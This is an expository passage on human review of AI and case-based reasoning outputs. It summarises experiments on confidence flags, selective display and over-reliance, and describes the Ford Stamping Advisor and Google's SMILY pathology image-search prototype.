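| Decision | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Rank by confidence | Rank by expected loss |
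|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small personal loan | 30% | £500 | £150 | 1 | 3 |
| Car loan | 10% | £8,000 | £800 | 2 | 2 |
| Mortgage | 2% | £100,000 | £2,000 | 3 | 1 |

A reviewer with time for one decision should look at the mortgage, provided that the reviewer can judge it better than the machine did.

Calculating expected loss requires realistic probabilities, not just scores that rank answers in the right order. COBB's scores ran from 0.445 to 0.865 in the earlier example. Subtracting them from 1 to estimate the chance of error would give values from 0.135 to 0.555, which differ by a factor of about four at most. An answer whose error would cause five times the loss of another's would then always rank higher, however unlikely the error was.

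### Experiments on selective display

Bansal and colleagues tested a display that presents support for a second answer only when the system is unsure. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The system showed its answer and confidence. For the reviews, it also highlighted the words that best supported its answer and, if its confidence was below the median, the words that best supported the opposite answer. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of the 25 low-confidence answers were wrong, compared with 1 of the other 25.

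People agreed with the system less often when its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped. But their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw only the answer and the confidence score. On the beer reviews, people with only the answer and score were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the system and 82 per cent for people working alone.

A visible confidence score already acts as a flag, and some participants used it as one. One reported accepting any answer with a confidence above 85 per cent. The experiment therefore measured what a second candidate adds to a flag, not whether flags help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that doubting an answer was not enough, because people still had to find the right one. The highlighted words also came from a review the participant was already reading, whereas a past case would add new information about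 how a similar problem turned out.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting an answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The simple displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version added a confidence prompt only when the system was unsure. Of three other displays, one made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one made them click to see it, and one made them choose for themselves first.

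| | Followed the system when it named the wrong ingredient | Found the right ingredient when the system was wrong | Found the right ingredient over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple displays | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Displays that made people think | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No system | – | 49% | 42% |

People who were made to think still over-relied on the system, since people without it did much better on the meals it got wrong. Adding the selective confidence prompt to the display made no significant difference.

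Waiting helped only when the system was wrong, which suggests delaying only flagged answers. Delaying all 1,000 answers by 30 seconds each would add more than eight hours, while delaying 150 would add 75 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues used their delay on every meal, so the effect of an occasional delay is unknown.

Another option is to hide the answer on flagged problems. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used wildlife conservation data to study how to tell people that a system has deferred a decision to them. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. A reviewer could likewise see Query 2 with cases B and C and decide whether the drinker was over the limit before seeing the black box's answer.

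### Flags on text

A long answer from a language model may contain dozens of claims, so a flag has to mark specific parts of it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long texts written by a language model and allowed them five checks per text. One interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed the most doubtful points in order of priority, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

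With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on points without errors, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5 per cent of the checked points correctly, against 62.5 per cent with the labels, but the study was small and this difference was not significant. As in the budget example, a better flag can be useful even if the reviewers' judgement stays the same. But U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, so the ranking may not explain all of the improvement.

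Marking uncertainty without limiting the number of checks has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. The model's uncertainty appeared as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, shading on individual words, or not at all. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups, with no significant differences.

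Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, though the study didn't test this. Showing scores for each step reduced web searches from 34 to 25 per cent of questions. People who saw these scores searched more often when the model was wrong (about 34 per cent of questions) than when it was right (16 per cent). Yet they were no more accurate, so noticing a doubtful answer and looking it up was often not enough to correct it. Villavicencio and colleagues also suspect that the model's uncertainty scores were overconfident.

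Accurate flags do not always save time either. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators correcting machine translations with or without highlights on likely errors. No type of highlight made them consistently faster, even when it marked passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed. Two thirds of the translators who used highlights were slower on biomedical texts than they were without them, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster on social media posts.

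None of these experiments paired a flag with past cases as evidence. They provide evidence about whether a flag directs attention well, but little about whether a conflicting case would then help the reviewer find the right answer.

### Relaxing about unflagged answers

The budget example assumed that nobody notices errors in unflagged answers. Suppose instead that, without flags, readers would notice and correct 20 of the 100 errors, leaving 80. The original flag would still be an improvement even if it led readers to ignore every unflagged answer, because only 62.5 errors would remain. But a flag that marked only 30 errors would leave 85, which is worse than having no flag.

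Participants in Mei and colleagues' study described this kind of inattention. One said of a possible error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another had not read the unmarked text carefully. But a third made an extra effort to check it when not in a hurry. These comments come from interviews, and Mei and colleagues did not count how many errors people missed in unmarked text.

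Evidence from medical imaging covers more people but is weaker about the cause. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, covering 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients. The software brought no benefit, and radiologists who used it had significantly lower sensitivity, finding a smaller share of the cancers. Paying less attention to unmarked areas could explain this, but the study was retrospective, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

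People can also misread what a system leaves out. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a system withheld some of its predictions and left clinicians to judge those conditions themselves. This reduced the overall harm from relying on wrong predictions, but clinicians missed more conditions. The paper suggests that they may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Only clinicians with no experience of AI did worse with the selective system, so training might help, although the experienced clinicians may have differed in other ways.

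A designer who hides an answer should therefore say that the system is unsure instead of leaving a blank. For unflagged answers, Mei and colleagues recommend telling users what the system has not checked and letting them switch to reviewing the whole text, but they did not test either remedy. A team could measure its own inattention by planting errors among the unflagged answers and counting how many errors reviewers miss. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, to see how thoroughly the translators worked.

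### Confident errors where cases are scarce

Careful reviewers still miss errors that receive high confidence scores. In Bansal and colleagues' sets of reviews, one of the eight errors was above the confidence threshold, and they suggest that participants had trouble spotting such errors.

Such errors are a particular risk where the case base has few similar cases. If the black box and the case-based reasoner make the same mistake about the 45 kg driver, who is lighter than anyone on file, the distance between their solutions is zero. In COBB's weighted average, the reasoner's low confidence can lower the score by only about 0.03, so the answer will probably rank too high to be flagged.

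A warning of poor coverage would be based on how similar the nearest case is, rather than on the score. The team could set aside 30 of its 150 flags for the answers whose nearest cases are least similar. This would be worthwhile if those answers were wrong more often than the 30 flagged answers they replaced. But the warning could miss the 45 kg driver if the case base did not record weight.

Random audits can find errors that neither the score nor the similarity reveals. If the team picks 50 of the 850 unflagged answers at random and checks them against the true outcomes, it has about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 errors. One audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, because two errors in 50 would be consistent with a rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. If ten such audits found 24 errors in 500 answers, the range would narrow to about 3 to 7 per cent.

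An audit needs a reliable outcome to check against, such as a blood test. If reviewers relied on their own judgement instead, at the rates in the example, they would correct about 1.6 errors in 50 unflagged answers and introduce about 2.4 new ones. An audit is useful mainly for showing where the score fails, so that the team can change the score or add cases.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that a system might also explain why its answer could be wrong, even when the person agrees with it. A system that uses past cases could do this by showing the nearest unlike neighbour beside a few unflagged answers. None of the experiments in this section tested this idea, random audits or warnings of poor coverage.

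## Reports from engineering and medicine

Reports on systems built for engineers and doctors can show whether a display of similar past cases suits their work. Experiments that count people's errors on bird photographs or invented loan decisions can't show this. The reports also sometimes reveal uses that the designers did not plan, but they seldom show whether a display reduces errors, because that requires many decisions with known outcomes and a comparison with people who work without the display.

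The Stamping Advisor retrieves past cases for car parts, and SMILY does so for tissue samples. With both, the user compares the cases with a person's design or diagnosis rather than a black-box system's answer.

### Past problems on a drawing

Car makers stamp parts such as hoods and fenders out of sheet metal. Before production, a feasibility engineer checks the design for features that could make the metal split, wrinkle, or spring back towards its original shape, or that may require too many dies (the shaped tools that press the part). Engineers at Ford said they often judged a design by remembering earlier ones, which new engineers could not do.

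The Stamping Advisor, which Leake, Birnbaum and colleagues (1999), in *Integrating Information Resources*, describe, supplements the engineer's memory with records of past parts. It works as follows:

1. It selects past parts of the same type, so it compares a fender only with other fenders.
2. It considers each class of features separately. A fender has ten, of which eight are regions such as the headlamp opening and two concern the material.
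3. For each class, it finds the most similar past parts, using the weighted nearest-neighbour method.
4. It places a summary of the past problems over each region of the computer drawing. The summary is green if similar parts support the design, yellow if they had limited problems, and red if the problems were more serious.

The summaries appear without the engineer having to request them. Some engineers check a drawing by tracing around its edge, so they are already looking where the summaries appear.

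In one example, the headlamp opening of a fender is red because similar openings had two problems that nobody could resolve. The nose and the wheel opening are yellow, with one unresolved problem each, and everything else is green. Clicking on a summary opens the past cases and shows how engineers dealt with them, for example by changing the shape, finding a reason why the problem did not apply, or accepting the extra cost because the shape looked good. The system also drafts a search of Ford's design manuals for the problem, which the engineer can edit before running it.

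Searching by region lets the system use a past fender that has a similar headlamp opening but a very different overall shape. This would not work if most problems came from interactions between regions. Leake and colleagues contrast their system with Clavier, which warned of problems in the layout of parts in an autoclave, a pressurised oven. Clavier compared whole layouts because the parts' effects on one another were hard to separate. The Stamping Advisor allows for some interactions. If the metal seems likely to spring back in two adjacent regions, the system gives more weight to past cases with that problem.

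### What the colours leave out

The colours show how serious past problems were, but they do not estimate how likely a problem is. Green is the hardest colour to interpret. In the fender example, regions are green because the search found no other problems, which could mean either that 20 similar openings had caused no trouble or that the records contained nothing similar. The published descriptions include no separate colour for the second case. An engineer who skipped green regions might therefore overlook the most unusual shapes, for which past parts are the poorest guide. A fourth colour for regions without a close match would avoid this.

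The stored outcomes are also less certain than a blood test result. As the engineer works, the system records the problems considered, the past parts consulted and the decision on each problem. It turns this record into a report for colleagues and a new case for the case base. The case therefore shows what engineers decided, which may differ from what happened when the factory made the part. If an engineer wrongly dismissed a risk, the case could reassure the next engineer who faces it. *Task-Based Knowledge Management*, a shorter paper on the same system by Leake, Birnbaum and colleagues, suggests adding reports of unexpected problems from the factory floor, which would help correct such mistakes.

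### Adding a bracketing pair

The 1999 papers do not mention a bracketing pair. The window they describe lists past problems in similar regions, but it need not include the most similar region that caused no problem. Leake and colleagues say in a 2001 paper that the interface adjusts what it selects and emphasises as the designer's needs and attention change.

A bracketing pair would be useful for a yellow region because the engineer could compare the new headlamp opening with the most similar one that caused a problem and the most similar one that did not. Without the problem-free case, the engineer may not be able to tell whether the new shape is on the safe side of the boundary.

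### Was the Stamping Advisor in daily use?

Indiana University's project web page, *Proactive Case-Based (CBR) Design Support*, calls the Stamping Advisor a prototype. According to the 1999 papers, Ford was applying its methods to new systems, but that does not mean engineers used the Stamping Advisor itself every day.

The longer paper won an award for the best application paper at its conference, whose proceedings were published as *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (edited by Althoff, Bergmann and Branting, 1999). Neither 1999 paper reports testing the system with engineers to measure, for example, how many problems they found with it or how much time it saved. The interviews support the claim that the display matches the way some engineers work. The bronchiolitis system came closer to deployment, since doctors used it in a hospital for a season.

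### Letting pathologists decide what counts as similar

SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) is a prototype from Google that helps pathologists compare a tissue sample with samples from past patients. Cai, Reif and colleagues tested it on prostate cancer in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). Pathologists give this cancer a grade that indicates its likely severity and usually determines the treatment, but samples with different grades can look alike.

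The researchers designed SMILY over several months with three pathologists, who wanted to see nearest unlike neighbours, the most similar images from different diagnoses. One described this as a safety net, a way to ask "what else could this look like?" Their request fits Gates and colleagues' suggestion that conflicting cases may be more useful to experts in a difficult field than to people judging drinkers, although three pathologists are too few to settle the matter.

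SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 128 numbers, which represents a point in space. It then shows about 15 of the nearest past images on each page, with their diagnoses. The user can restrict the results to the diagnoses they want to compare. Because the network was not designed for pathology, it may match images on features that don't matter to the diagnosis. Pathologists can correct the search in three ways:

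- **By region:** they crop the image to the part that matters, such as one gland, and search with that.
- **By example:** they pick results that show what they are looking for. SMILY averages the points for those images and searches near the average.
- **By concept:** they move a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as glands that have fused together.

For the slider, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate images that have the feature from images that don't. The direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups is the direction in which the feature increases. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction:

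$$q' = q + s\,v$$

Here $q$ is the point for the patient's image, $v$ is the direction for the feature, $s$ is the slider's setting, and $q'$ is the new point to search from. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one the researchers got from all their labelled images.

To check that the tools worked, pathologists rated search results from 1 to 7 on how strongly the desired feature appeared, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

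| Tool | Average rating before refinement | Average rating after refinement | How often refinement increased the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

In other tests comparing SMILY with an ordinary grid of similar images, 12 pathologists each diagnosed three samples with each tool. The samples were chosen from those on which pathologists had previously disagreed. The table shows the 12 pathologists' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

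| | Ordinary grid | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Capability of the system | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.67 | 5.58 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. With it, they also viewed fewer pages of results, because they could refine a poor search instead of clicking through to less similar images.

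### Testing the search and their own judgement

The pathologists also used the tools to investigate why SMILY had returned images with an unexpected diagnosis. They couldn't tell at first whether the search had matched an irrelevant feature or had found something they had missed. One began to doubt their own diagnosis after the same unexpected condition kept appearing. Pathologists reran the search without the feature they thought was misleading it. If the unexpected images disappeared, that feature had probably caused them.

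A user could test a conflicting case in the same way. Query 2 is a drinker who had 4 units in 3.25 hours. A search on units alone would still return C, who also had 4 units and was under the limit, so the conflict doesn't depend on how the formula treats the difference in hours. Such a test shows only which features produced the match, so the user still has to know whether those features matter.

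Some pathologists used the slider for fused glands to see a range of samples between grades 3 and 4, and judged where the new sample belonged. This is like a bracketing pair with several more cases in between, and shows more clearly where the diagnosis changes. The slider was less reliable at the extremes. At its highest setting, it returned some harmless tissue with small dots that looked like heavily fused glands.

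Other pathologists felt reassured when refining a search produced more images with the diagnosis they suspected. This is weaker evidence than it appears, particularly with the example tool, which ignores the patient's image once the user has picked examples. A pathologist who suspects grade 3 and picks two grade 3 images will probably get more grade 3 images, whatever the patient's tissue looks like. One participant similarly wondered how much of the result from the sliders reflected their own interpretation.

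Cai and colleagues recognise this risk of confirmation bias. They suggest the system could show refinements the user has not tried, or flag when a refinement has produced more evidence for a different diagnosis. Keeping the original results on the screen might also help, since the user's expectations did not influence them.

### Too few decisions to measure errors

Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between SMILY and the ordinary grid (p = 0.55). The study was too small to rule out a loss of accuracy, although they describe the result as showing none. The 12 pathologists made only 36 diagnoses in total with each interface. If about 70 per cent were correct, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 21 percentage points, so SMILY could have made the pathologists considerably more or less accurate. There was also some doubt about the diagnoses counted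 as correct, since pathologists had disagreed about these samples before.

By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the error rate from 20 to 15 per cent would take about 900 diagnoses with each interface. If each pathologist made three diagnoses with each interface, that would require 300 pathologists. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

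Other expert studies have been as small or smaller. Lamy and colleagues (2019) had 11 people try a visual display of similar breast-cancer cases, and Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2004) had two experts try a display for designing medicine tablets. Both experts preferred pictures to text, but this is weak evidence, because two people choosing at random would both pick the pictures a quarter of the time.

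A system in daily use could collect far more decisions than a laboratory study. The Stamping Advisor already recorded the cases engineers consulted and what they decided, and reports from the factory floor would have added the outcomes. If Ford had also turned off the coloured summaries for a random half of new parts, it could have compared how many problems reached production with and without them.
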